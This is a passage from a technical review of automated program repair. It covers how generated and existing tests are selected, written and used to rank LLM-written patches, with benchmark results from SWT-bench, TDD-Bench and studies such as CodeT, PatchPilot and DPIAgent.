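The tests sometimes did harm too. Trae Agent solved 43 new issues with TestPrune but failed on 17 that it had solved without it. Such losses happened mainly because the selected tests missed the buggy behaviour, and when they all passed, the agent stopped before fixing the bug.

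### Skipping tests that a patch cannot affect

TestPrune has to predict which functions a fix will change, but once a candidate patch exists, the changed code is known. If a filter has recorded which code each test runs, it can skip every test that runs none of the changed code, because the result should be the same as before. Done properly, this technique, called regression test selection, saves time without changing which patches pass, whereas TestPrune may drop a test that would have caught a bad patch.

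In *When Automated Program Repair Meets Regression Testing* (2024), Lou, Yang and colleagues studied the savings using about 2.5 million patches that 12 pre-LLM repair tools generated for 395 real Java bugs. They kept the patches that compiled, about 85%, and compared matching tests to changes by class, by method and by individual statement. Matching by class is the least precise because it selects a test even if the test runs only an unchanged method of the changed class.

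The share of test runs avoided depended heavily on the tool. Matching by class avoided between 5% and 67% on average, and matching by statement avoided between 6% and 86%. Matching by method was almost as good as matching by statement.

The figures are low mostly because the tools also stopped testing a patch as soon as it failed. They first ran the test that exposed the bug, and with most tools around 90% of the patches failed it, leaving few further tests to skip. For patches that passed every test, selection by method avoided at least 95% of test runs with every tool.

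An LLM pipeline that keeps the patches with the fewest failures has to count every failure, so it can't stop testing a patch at the first one. When Lou and colleagues measured this case with a Java version of GenProg, matching by statement reduced the average number of test runs per bug from about 1.59 million to 24,000. On the largest project, selecting tests for all the patches from one tool took 13 seconds, while those patches otherwise needed about four hours of testing.

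Similar savings are probably possible in Python. In the TestPrune experiments, an average of 322 tests per task in Lite and 528 in Verified ran a function changed by the reference patch. This is less than 5% of the full suite. The savings would be smaller for a candidate that edits a widely used function.

Running the tests most likely to fail first also saves time, but less than test selection does. For PraPR, the tool that produced the most patches, the best ordering avoided 15% of test runs, while even selection by class avoided 37%. Ordering also doesn't help when a filter needs every result.

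### Flaky tests

All of these methods assume that a test gives the same result each time it runs on the same code. A test that doesn't is called flaky. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found flaky test suites in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Some of these suites occasionally failed on the reference patch.

Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks because the reference patch did not reliably pass the developers' tests or could not be evaluated without errors. In Django, some web requests occasionally returned server errors unrelated to the patch. Other tasks had faulty test setups, and some slow tests in the mathematics library SymPy ran out of time. A time limit can therefore cause correct patches to be rejected, particularly if many candidates share one machine.

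Even slightly flaky tests can make a filter discard a correct patch. If three tests each fail at random in 5% of runs, a correct patch has about a 14% chance of failing at least one. With 40 candidates, others will almost certainly have no random failures, so the fewest-failures rule will discard a correct patch that does. If no other candidate is correct, the issue goes unsolved.

Running fewer tests reduces the risk of a false reject. Rerunning the failures and rejecting a patch only if the same test fails twice also reduces it, and in this example would bring it below 1%. The reruns take little compute because most tests pass the first time.

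However, the patch itself may cause the inconsistent results. Two issues in SWE-bench Lite involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference patches sort the items, but some candidates in *Large Language Monkeys* did not, and they passed only when the items happened to be in the right order. Rerunning failures gives such a patch a second chance to pass. To catch it, the filter would also have to rerun tests that passed, and check that they always pass on the original code.

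## Writing reproduction tests from an issue report

Regression tests come with the project, but a repair system usually has to write the reproduction test itself, using only the issue report and the unfixed code. It can run the test on that code and read the error, but it can't check that the test will pass after a correct fix, because no fix exists yet.

### Tests that reject a correct patch

A model could get the test for the Django username bug wrong in either of these ways:

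```python
# Test 1: wrong module name
from django.contrib.auth.validator import ASCIIUsernameValidator

# Test 2: invented error message
def test_trailing_newline_is_rejected(self):
    with self.assertRaisesMessage(ValidationError,
                                  "Username cannot end with a newline."):
        ASCIIUsernameValidator()("ada\n")
```

Both tests would reject every correct patch. Test 1 fails because the module's real name is `validators`, so Python stops at the import, before reaching the buggy code. The error log makes this obvious. The problem with Test 2 is harder to catch. It fails on the old code because the validator accepts the newline, which is the reported bug, but it still fails after a correct fix because Django's message has different wording.

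Bad imports in generated tests sometimes come from the issue report. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue for the mathematics library SymPy in which the reporter's sample code used NumPy. The model used NumPy in its test too, but the test could not work because SymPy's test environment does not include NumPy.

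They also sorted 449 tests written by GPT-4o according to what happened on the unfixed code, and then ran each test with the reference patch:

| Result on the unfixed code | Tests | Passed with the reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion failed | 224 | 113 (50%) |
| The test ran but failed in another way | 94 | 46 (49%) |
| The test did not run properly | 88 | 8 (9%) |
| The test passed | 43 | not a reproduction |

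A test that crashes before it checks anything is therefore unlikely to be a good reproduction test. But about half of the tests that failed on an assertion still failed with the developers' fix applied.

Passing with the reference patch doesn't prove that a test is fair, either. A short issue for jackson-core, a Java library for reading JSON data, concerns a method called `getTextBuffer`. On an empty buffer it returned `null` at first, and an empty array after a call to another method. The reporter wanted the same value each time but was "not sure which" of the two was right. The developers' test requires an array of length zero both times. A generated test, shortened here, requires more:

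```java
char[] first = buffer.getTextBuffer();
buffer.contentsAsString();
char[] second = buffer.getTextBuffer();
assertNotNull(first);
assertSame(first, second);   // the very same array object
```

Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, call this test too strict, although the developers' fix passes it. A patch that created a new empty array on each call would pass the developers' test but fail this one. A patch that returned `null` both times would do what the reporter asked but fail both tests. More generally, a fail-to-pass test may depend on an interface or message specific to the reference patch, so a different fix that also resolves the issue would fail it (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026).

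Over-specific tests are only one of several common faults. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 failed tests that two open-source tools wrote with small OpenAI models. One test, for the data library xarray, expected two dimension names in the reverse of the order the program returned. Another, for Django, tried to load data into a table it had never created. Such mechanical and implementation errors were more common than misunderstandings of the issue. That is fairly good news, because a system can often find these errors by running the test. When the researchers added advice about the specific type of error to the issue description, 7 of 11 tests improved.

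### How benchmarks score generated tests

SWT-bench adapts SWE-bench's tasks to test generation. The system writes tests from the issue and the unpatched code, and the benchmark runs them with and without the reference patch. Mündler and colleagues count an issue as reproduced if at least one generated test fails without the patch and passes with it, and no generated test fails with the patch. Tests that pass both times don't affect the result.

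TDD-Bench Verified, from IBM, applies the same fail-to-pass check to 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It runs only the tests that the system added or changed, whereas SWT-bench runs the whole files that contain them. SWT-bench also has a Verified subset of 433 tasks, and systems tend to score about the same on both.

Neither benchmark runs the tests on wrong patches, so a high score is weak evidence that a system's tests can separate good candidates from bad ones, which is where SWEPatchTest exposed a weakness. A test as strict as the `getTextBuffer` one can also get a full score, because the benchmarks run it on only one correct patch.

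In 2024, even the basic fail-to-pass condition was hard to meet. Mündler and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 276 issues in SWT-bench Lite. When asked directly for a test, GPT-4 succeeded on 3.6% of them. A patch format that tolerated more errors raised this to 9.4%. The best agent, a version of SWE-agent told to run its tests before submitting them, reached 18.5%.

Part of the difficulty was knowing where the test belonged. On a subset of 172 issues, telling GPT-4 which test file to edit raised its success rate from 8.1% to 15.1%. Showing it the reference patch and the files changed by that patch raised the rate only to 10.5%, and showing it a wrong patch had the same effect. GPT-4 apparently struggled more with the project's testing conventions than with working out the fix.

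Writing a test also seemed to be a different skill from fixing the bug. SWE-agent reproduced 44 of the Lite issues and fixed 50, but did both for only 7, about as many as expected by chance. A system can therefore sometimes write a valid test for a bug that its patches usually miss, which is encouraging for using tests to filter patches.

### Getting a test to fail for the right reason

LIBRO, a 2023 tool designed for Java, samples several tests and compares their errors with the issue report. Mündler and colleagues adapted it to Python. Their version generates five tests per issue, runs them all on the old code, and selects the one whose error most resembles the problem description. Agentless instead selects the most common script that reproduces the issue.

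LIBRO's rule suits reports that quote a crash message. It probably helps less with bugs like the username one, where the test should fail because no error is raised. With GPT-4, LIBRO succeeded on 14.1% of SWT-bench Lite issues. Choosing perfectly among five samples would have raised that to 20.3%.

Agents can run a test, read the error and revise the test, which makes missing modules and misspelled functions easy to fix. But an agent that keeps editing until the error looks right can end up with a test that no longer targets the bug. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) found that agents in several languages had trouble preserving the target behaviour through repeated revisions.

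A tool called AssertFlip avoids many of these errors by starting from a test that passes. For the username bug, it would first have the model write a test asserting that the validator accepts `"ada\n"`. If this test passes on the old code, the imports and setup must work. AssertFlip then inverts the assertion and asks a model to review the result. The inverted test can still be wrong about what a correct fix should do.

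e-Otter++, the system that Ahmed and colleagues built, relies on a critic. After each run, an LLM reads the issue and the error log and judges whether the test failed for the reported reason. If it decides that the test did not, it points to the faulty line and any relevant text in the issue, and names functions whose code might help. The model then rewrites the test, and the loop repeats up to ten times.

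This loop raised the share of fail-to-pass tests on TDD-Bench Verified from 32.3% to 39.9% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, removing the critic and allowing only one repair cut the share from 37.2% to 29.4%. Long loops rarely helped, since fewer than 2% of the tests that needed all ten attempts were fail-to-pass.

The critic often makes mistakes. When Ahmed and colleagues gave a GPT-4o critic the tests from an earlier version of their system, 72% of those it approved were fail-to-pass. It also rejected 128 of 449 valid tests written by developers. A critic given only the failure on the old code is unlikely to catch an invented error message, because that failure looks correct.

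### Using imperfect patches to choose a test

To check that a test will pass on correctly fixed code, a system needs some version of the fixed program. The reference patch isn't available, but a repair system has many candidate patches, and some may be correct. Both e-Otter++ and DPIAgent use such candidates in place of the reference patch.

e-Otter++ first needs a varied set of tests to choose from. Raising the model's randomness gives some variety, but every sample still starts from the same prompt and can inherit the same misunderstanding. Ahmed and colleagues therefore vary the prompt, producing ten tests per issue. Five prompts include different parts of the information gathered from the code. The other five use rewritten versions of the issue:

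- one puts the report into a standard format with steps to reproduce and expected behaviour;
- one simplifies the language;
- one removes code snippets, which would have avoided the NumPy mistake;
- one adds a first attempt at a test;
- one adds a first attempt at a fix.

After the repair loop, at least one of the ten tests was fail-to-pass for 71.7% of TDD-Bench Verified issues. To select one test, e-Otter++ takes the five most common patches from Agentless and runs every test on the old code and on each patched version. It keeps the tests that go from fail to pass on at least one patch, prefers those that failed on an assertion, and breaks ties by how much of the changed code they run. If none do, it keeps all ten and chooses by coverage.

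Most of the improvement came from checking the tests against the surrogate patches. A test chosen at random from the ten was fail-to-pass for 44.7% of issues, and one chosen by coverage alone for 47.4%. Choosing at random from the tests that survived the patch check raised the rate to 61.8%, and the full procedure reached 63.0%. The process cost about $2.75 per issue with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including the patches, which a repair system would generate anyway.

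*DPIAgent* (2026) describes a newer system with a similar selection step. Its agent first explores the code and must write down the bug's location and cause, the expected behaviour and a plan for the test. It gets the tools for editing files only after doing this. The system runs this process on the original issue and on five rewrites of it, producing six candidate tests. SWE-agent supplies three surrogate patches.

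DPIAgent also discards tests that no surrogate patch turns from fail to pass, unless that would leave none. It then ranks the rest by the number of patches that do so, and uses coverage only to break ties. Suppose that one surrogate patch for the username bug repairs only the ASCII validator and the other two repair both validators in different ways:

| Test | ASCII-only patch | Correct patch 1 | Correct patch 2 | Score |
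|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a newline in ASCII names | passes | passes | passes | 3 |
| Rejects a newline in both kinds of name | fails | passes | passes | 2 |
| Expects an invented error message | fails | fails | fails | 0 |

The ranking correctly eliminates the test with the invented message. But it puts the ASCII test above the better test, which covers both validators, because a test earns a point for accepting a patch whether the patch is correct or wrong. This kind of selection protects against overly strict tests and can therefore favour lenient ones. SWT-bench would not penalise the choice, since the reference patch passes both tests.

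Using candidate patches to choose the test that will evaluate them is also somewhat circular. If all the surrogate patches reflect the same misunderstanding, the system may discard the one test that would expose it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using separate systems to generate the surrogate patches and the final patch, though this costs more. It should help to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes.

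The measured gains from DPIAgent's two components are smaller with stronger models:

| Model | SWE-agent | DPIAgent, one test | DPIAgent, choosing among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 60.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% | 79.0% | 81.4% |

These are success rates on SWT-bench Verified. With Opus 4.5, at least one of the six tests succeeded on 89.2% of issues, so the selection step missed a successful test on nearly 8% of issues. *DPIAgent* attributes this to the candidates' behaviour differing more subtly than with the other models, which made them harder to tell apart using the surrogate patches.

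### Training open models to write tests

The systems above depend on commercial models, and some companies can't send their code to an outside provider. In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models that a company can run on its own machines. They collected about 41,000 pull requests from 2,600 Python projects, leaving out the projects in SWT-bench, and used the roughly 23,000 that were short enough for training. The models learned to predict the developers' test changes from the issue and the relevant files.

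At inference time, SWE-Tester picks four likely test files and generates eight edits for each. It discards edits that don't apply or that introduce errors such as a failed import, and requires at least one test to fail on the old code. It then chooses the edit that recurs most often or has the most close variants among the remaining edits. It does not use surrogate patches.

Training raised the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder from 1.4% to 11.8% on SWT-bench Verified. The 32-billion version rose from 9.9% to 14.1%, the best result in the study. Much of the smaller model's gain came from learning to write edits that apply, which rose from 31% to 85% of its output. The success rate was still rising at 32 candidates, so sampling more could help if computing time is available. These models are still far behind current commercial ones, and even the best would leave a filter without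 a valid test for about 86% of issues.

### The best results so far

| Benchmark | System and model | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-bench Lite | GPT-4, asked directly | 2024 | 3.6% |
| SWT-bench Lite | SWE-agent told to run its tests, GPT-4 | 2024 | 18.5% |
| SWT-bench Lite | e-Otter++, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2026 | 52.5% |
| TDD-Bench Verified | e-Otter++, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2026 | 63.0% |
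| SWT-bench Verified | e-Otter++, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2026 | 62.1% |
| SWT-bench Verified | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 2026 | 79.8% |
| SWT-bench Verified | DPIAgent with test selection, GPT-5 | 2026 | 86.2% |

DPIAgent's August 2026 result is the highest among published open-source systems on SWT-bench Verified. On TDD-Bench Verified, the highest published score is still 63.0%, which e-Otter++ reached with a model from early 2025. The gap between these two results is little evidence of a difference between the benchmarks themselves, because e-Otter++ scores almost the same on both.

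Better models account for much of the progress since 2024. Ordinary SWE-agent rose from 15.9% with GPT-4 on the Lite subset to 76.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 on Verified. The subsets differ, so the exact size of the increase means little, but it is far larger than the gain from any change in method described here.

Familiarity with the benchmarks may also account for some of it. Both Verified sets reuse SWE-bench tasks, and some of the answers were in leading models' training data. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested e-Otter++ on 267 issues from 2025, all later than the model's training data, and its fail-to-pass rate dropped from 63.0% to 42.7%. Those issues came from 152 mostly less popular projects, whose reports may be harder to follow, so memorised answers are probably not the only reason for the drop.

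### Other languages and private code

Kusama and colleagues measured test writing in eight languages, using 340 issues and SWT-bench's definition of success. Their results, from September 2026, include some of the newest models that researchers have tested on this task:

| Agent and model | Python | Java | C++ | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 82.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 65.3% |
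| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 67.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 56.5% |

Python had an above-average success rate in all 12 combinations of agent and model tested, so results from Python alone probably overstate how well a system would do in other languages. The C++ projects were also the largest, averaging nearly a million lines, so their size may be an obstacle as well as the language.

In the same paper, Opus 5 wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for 79.4% of the issues, but its success rate was only 65.3% because on about 14% of the issues it also wrote a test that failed with the developers' fix. A filter that required a patch to pass every generated test would wrongly reject the developers' fix on all of those issues.

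One way to write fewer such tests is to fill the gaps in the report first. In *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches the code and writes a detailed specification that covers, among other things, how to reproduce the bug and how to tell that it is gone. One Django issue report left out the encoding name that Python uses for `.Z` files, and a model working from the report alone guessed it wrong. REAgent's specification included the name.

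From each specification, REAgent writes a patch and ten test scripts. If the patch fails any script, another agent looks for contradictions, omissions and ambiguities in the specification, and the process starts again. The patch and the tests could end up sharing the same mistake, so Kuang and colleagues checked the scripts against the reference patches. They counted a script as correct only if its reproduction tests went from failing to passing and its regression tests passed throughout.

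When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus wrote scripts directly from issues sampled from SWE-bench Lite, Verified and Pro, an average of 12.97% were correct. With the same models and tasks, REAgent reached 23.44% after one round of refining the specification and 46.41% after four, although the paper's detailed results average slightly less, about 22% and 44%. Direct generation did worst on the Pro sample, which contained no Python tasks, with 10% to 11% correct. Refining the specification evidently improves the scripts considerably, but more than half were still wrong after four rounds.

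These figures are far below DPIAgent's 86%, but the results are not comparable. REAgent used different models, and Kuang and colleagues judged every script it wrote, while DPIAgent submits the best of six attempts. Kuang and colleagues also required each script's regression tests to pass.

Java results are similarly modest. Ahmed and Shinnar adapted e-Otter++ to Java and tested it on 250 issues from open-source projects. It produced a fail-to-pass test for 43.6% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2. A version without the final selection step, run with Claude on 150 issues from a private IBM project, succeeded on only six (4%).

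The private issues were harder. Their descriptions were shorter and rarely included code, and 84% asked for new features, compared with 29% in the public set. A new feature often adds classes and functions, and a test has to call them by name before anyone has chosen the names. If the model guesses different names from the developer's, the test won't compile, however well it captures the request. In Java, this failure looks the same as one caused by a bad import, and a filter that used the test would reject every patch with other names.

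Ahmed and Shinnar then gave the model the names of the new classes and functions from the developers' patches, and the success rate rose from 4% to 20%. With these hints, the system wrote a valid test for 11 of the 24 private bug reports, about the same rate as on public ones, but for only 19 of the 126 feature requests.

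## Ranking candidates by their test results

Once a repair system has run its tests on every candidate, it needs a rule for turning the passes and failures into a choice. The rule matters because some of the tests are likely to be wrong. Suppose that a model has written ten patches for the username bug and that they fall into four groups:

| Test | A: fixes both validators (2 copies) | B: fixes only the ASCII one (3 copies) | C: only adds a comment (4 copies) | D: fixes both but drops the plus sign (1 copy) |
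|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a newline in ASCII names | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Rejects a newline in Unicode names | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Expects an invented error message | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Accepts "ada" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Accepts "ada+news" | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Expects the old pattern's exact text | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Tests passed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

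The top three are reproduction tests and the bottom three are regression tests. Only A is correct.

### Filters, counts and PatchPilot's rule

A hard filter accepts a patch only if it passes every test. Here it would discard all ten patches, because none of them produces the invented message. Ranking the patches by the number of tests they pass puts A first. The test for the invented message doesn't affect this ranking because every patch fails it, but two more outdated tests like the last one would put C ahead.

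*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compares all-or-nothing rules with rules that give partial credit. The partial-credit rules consistently chose better candidates across seven open models, on benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one faulty test can cancel the evidence from all the others, so the outcome depends heavily on which tests the model happened to write.

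A plain count gives a reproduction test no more weight than any of the old tests, which usually far outnumber it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *PatchPilot*, describe a repair pipeline that gives the reproduction test priority. It writes at most one such test per issue and takes its regression tests from three existing test files. Each patch then gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = *R* + (regression tests failed ÷ regression tests run)

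*R* is 1 if the patch fails the reproduction test and 0 if it passes. The fraction never exceeds 1, so a patch that fails the reproduction test can't rank above one that passes it. If every patch fails the reproduction test, the regression tests determine the order, as under Agentless's fallback rule.

With the ASCII newline test as the reproduction test, A and B both score 1/3, D scores 2/3 and C scores 1. The rule puts C, the useless patch, last, but it can't separate A from B because only the Unicode test distinguishes them. PatchPilot uses an LLM to break such ties.

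Li and colleagues compared ways of selecting patches on SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Majority voting solved 116 of the 300 issues, selection with the reproduction test alone solved 111, and selection with both reproduction and regression tests solved 125. They suggest that the reproduction test alone let through patches that fixed the bug but broke something else. The drop of five issues from majority voting could also be due to chance or to no longer using the vote. In Agentless, reproduction tests brought most of the gain, but regression tests had already removed some bad patches. Both results suggest that a reproduction test is safer when combined with regression tests.

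### CodeT: agreement between programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, developed a rule for short programming problems that come with no tests at all. The model writes 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each problem, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It then groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group *S* a score:

*f*(*S*) = |*S*ₓ| × |*S*ᵧ|

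Here |*S*ₓ| is the number of programs in the group and |*S*ᵧ| is the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number, and the model has written three programs and five tests. Two of the programs pass tests 1, 2 and 3, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The third program passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5 and scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT submits one of the two programs that agree, although the third passes more tests.

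The rule assumes that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. It groups programs by behaviour, so two correct programs with different code don't split the vote, whereas in Agentless they can.

CodeT raised the share of problems that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Ten tests per problem were enough for about half of that gain. On CodeContests, which contains much harder competition problems, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

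Counting programs as well as tests sometimes changed which group ranked first. In one HumanEval task, the program must check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. The correct group had 61 programs and passed 218 tests, but ranking by tests alone would have favored a group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary and passed 226.

The quality of the tests also mattered. When the weaker model InCoder wrote both the programs and the tests, CodeT solved 34.4% of the problems in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests instead, CodeT solved 50.3% with InCoder's programs.

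CodeT fails when the wrong programs agree with one another. One task included the phrase "sum( first index value, last index value)", which means adding the first and last values. Four programs that summed the whole list outranked three correct ones. With an older model, CodeT failed to rank an available correct program first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these failures to the model misunderstanding the problem.

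In issue repair, CodeT's score can favor a patch that does nothing, because such a patch passes nearly all the regression tests. If the score used all six tests in the username example, C would rank first with 4 × 3 = 12, ahead of B with 9 and A with 8. With only the three reproduction tests, C scores zero, and A and D form a group that scores 3 × 2 = 6, ahead of B with 3. The regression tests can then separate A from D. A repair system should therefore probably compute this kind of score using only tests that fail on the old code.

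Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline, for example in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement to discard invalid tests. *B4* (2024) replaces the product with an estimate of the probability of the whole pattern of passes and failures if a given set of programs and tests were correct. In the hardest settings, this gave a relative improvement of up to 50% over the best simpler rule.

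### How much a pass is worth

The same piece of probability lies behind all these rules. Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is correct, and that a test passes correct patches at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. Then *pa* of all candidates are correct and pass, while (1 − *p*)*b* are wrong and pass. The precision of the accepted patches is therefore

precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

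For the invented filter in the first section, *p* is 30%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%, so the probability that a passing patch is correct is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. A pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by *a*/*b*. Passing a test that rejects most correct patches can therefore still be good evidence, if the test rejects an even larger share of the wrong ones.

In a 2024 experiment, Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both fixes and tests for the issues in SWT-bench Lite. They kept a fix only if every generated test either failed before the fix and passed after it, or passed both times. Without this filter, SWE-agent fixed 50 of the 276 issues, or 18%. Of the fixes that passed the filter, 47.8% were correct, but the filter kept only 20% of all correct fixes.

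Solving the formula for *b* shows that only about 5% of the wrong fixes passed. A correct fix was therefore about four times as likely to pass as a wrong one, even though the filter rejected four out of five correct fixes. About half of the accepted fixes a developer reviewed would be correct, instead of one in five without the filter. These percentages correspond to about 11 correct fixes among 23 accepted, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 67%.

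If a stronger model got 80% of its fixes right, a filter with the same two rates would raise precision from 80% to 94% but discard four in five correct fixes. Few users would accept that loss unless a wrong patch could do serious harm.

### Why more attempts do not raise precision

A system can make up for a low *a* by generating patches until one passes. Suppose that *p* is 20%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 5%, close to the values in the SWE-agent experiment, and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt then has a 4% chance of producing a correct patch that passes and a 4% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes.

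| Attempts allowed | At least one correct patch written | Correct patch submitted | Wrong patch submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| 10 | 89% | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| 40 | over 99% | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

More attempts make it more likely that the system submits something, but the submitted patch is still correct only half the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact formula. If *s* is the share of all patches that pass, here 8%, the chance of submitting a correct patch within *N* attempts is the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance can't exceed the precision. The result is the same if the system generates all *N* patches first and picks at random among those that pass.

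Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They challenged the idea that a weak model could match a strong one by generating enough attempts. To test it, they filtered programs with the ordinary HumanEval and MBPP tests, then used the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge which of the accepted programs were correct.

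Programs that passed the filter were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, several models would have stayed below GPT-4o's score for a single attempt. In one case, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to integers. It passed the ordinary tests because those tests contained only integers.

In practice, precision falls with each attempt because problems differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with an example whose values are based on Llama 3.1 8B. In this example, 58% of problems are easy, and the LLM solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones.

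With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the problem is probably one of the hard ones, so a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. On the third attempt, this falls to 42%.

If wrong answers carry a penalty, it can therefore be better to stop early even when compute is unlimited. Stroebl and colleagues also ran this comparison on HumanEval with real samples from four models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

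Their experiments made filtering easier than it is in issue repair by using human-written tests that were assumed never to reject a correct program. But they also made it harder in another way, because the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. A better filter would therefore raise the ceiling.

Iyengar's paper, the most detailed reply, confirms the ceiling but shows that it matters little for small budgets. Compared with a filter that accepts no wrong patches, false accepts can lower the chance of success by at most *N* × *b*, which is ten percentage points for ten attempts and a *b* of 1%.

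Iyengar also found that *b* is higher for stronger models, so their wrong programs pass more often. Weak models would then have low precision because few of their programs are correct, not because their wrong programs are unusually hard to catch.

The formula's ceiling also assumes that the system treats all accepted patches alike. If the system instead submits the patch with the highest score, the limit is the precision among top-scoring patches, which can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted patches. Ranking by score can help a filter with many tests if the highest scores go mostly to correct patches.

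These limits are not a reason to drop the filter. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, cite research showing that extra computing helps less when the answers aren't checked, and that the gap grows with the budget. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) treats both limits together. How far a method falls short of the best possible result depends on how well the model's samples cover the good answers and how often the check accepts right and wrong ones.

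### Tests that share a misreading

If several tests make their mistakes independently, each pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct. Suppose *p* is 20% and each test passes 80% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones. A patch that passes one test has a 33% chance of being correct, and one that passes three independent tests has a 67% chance. If the three tests are copies of each other, the chance stays at 33%.

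Generated tests usually fall somewhere in between. A model that overlooks Django's Unicode validator may write ten tests for the ASCII validator, each with a different username. The half-finished patch passes all ten, so a count of passed tests would make it look very safe, even though the last nine add almost no evidence.

Iyengar measured how strongly such mistakes overlap, though with LLM judges instead of tests. For a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted the answer. Taking a majority vote among more judges can even lower precision, when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

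Running more tests also can't supply information that the issue report leaves out. For example, a hundred generated tests would not settle what jackson-core's `getTextBuffer` should return for an empty buffer. Menet and colleagues prove a related limit for systems that feed test results back to the model. If the description is ambiguous, part of the error remains no matter how much feedback the model gets.

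### Google's Ensemble Pass Rate

In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Google researchers Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested a scoring rule on bugs from the company's own code. They built BRT Agent, which writes reproduction tests from bug reports, and ran it 20 times on each of 80 bugs that Google's developers had reported and fixed. The agent also received the files that the developers' fix had changed, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

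BRT Agent produced at least one test that failed on the buggy code for 85% of the bugs, but it produced one that also passed with the developers' fix for only 28%. A version of LIBRO adapted to Google's code reached 41% and 10%.

Of the 23 bugs with a valid test, Google's repair agent, Passerine, fixed 13 without the test and 17 when given it. But a system working on a new bug can't tell which of its failing tests are valid.

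Cheng and colleagues therefore used all of them. They took the generated tests that fail on the buggy code and defined a patch's Ensemble Pass Rate as the share of those tests that pass once the patch is applied. If there are 12 such tests and a patch makes 3 of them pass, its rate is 0.25. They computed this rate for 20 patches per bug, which Passerine had written without seeing any of the tests. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the developers' own test for the fix.

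| Patches selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Top 5 for each bug | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Top 3 for each bug | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Top 1 for each bug | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All patches above a rate of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The recall of 0.3 for the top patch is less of a problem than it looks, because the system needs only one correct patch per bug. The threshold has higher precision partly because it can select nothing when no patch scores well, whereas a top-1 rule always selects a patch.

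The threshold of 0.1 is low, since a patch can reach it by passing one or two of the generated tests. Yet nine in ten of the patches selected this way were correct. According to the precision formula, only about 3% of the wrong patches reached the threshold, compared with 60% of the correct ones.

Such a low threshold can work because many faulty tests give every patch the same result. Suppose a bug has 20 generated tests, and 17 of them fail on every patch because of a bad import or an invented message. The other three are valid. A correct patch then has a pass rate of 0.15, while a wrong one usually has a rate near zero. The 17 faulty tests lower the scores but don't change the order, whereas a hard filter would have rejected every patch.

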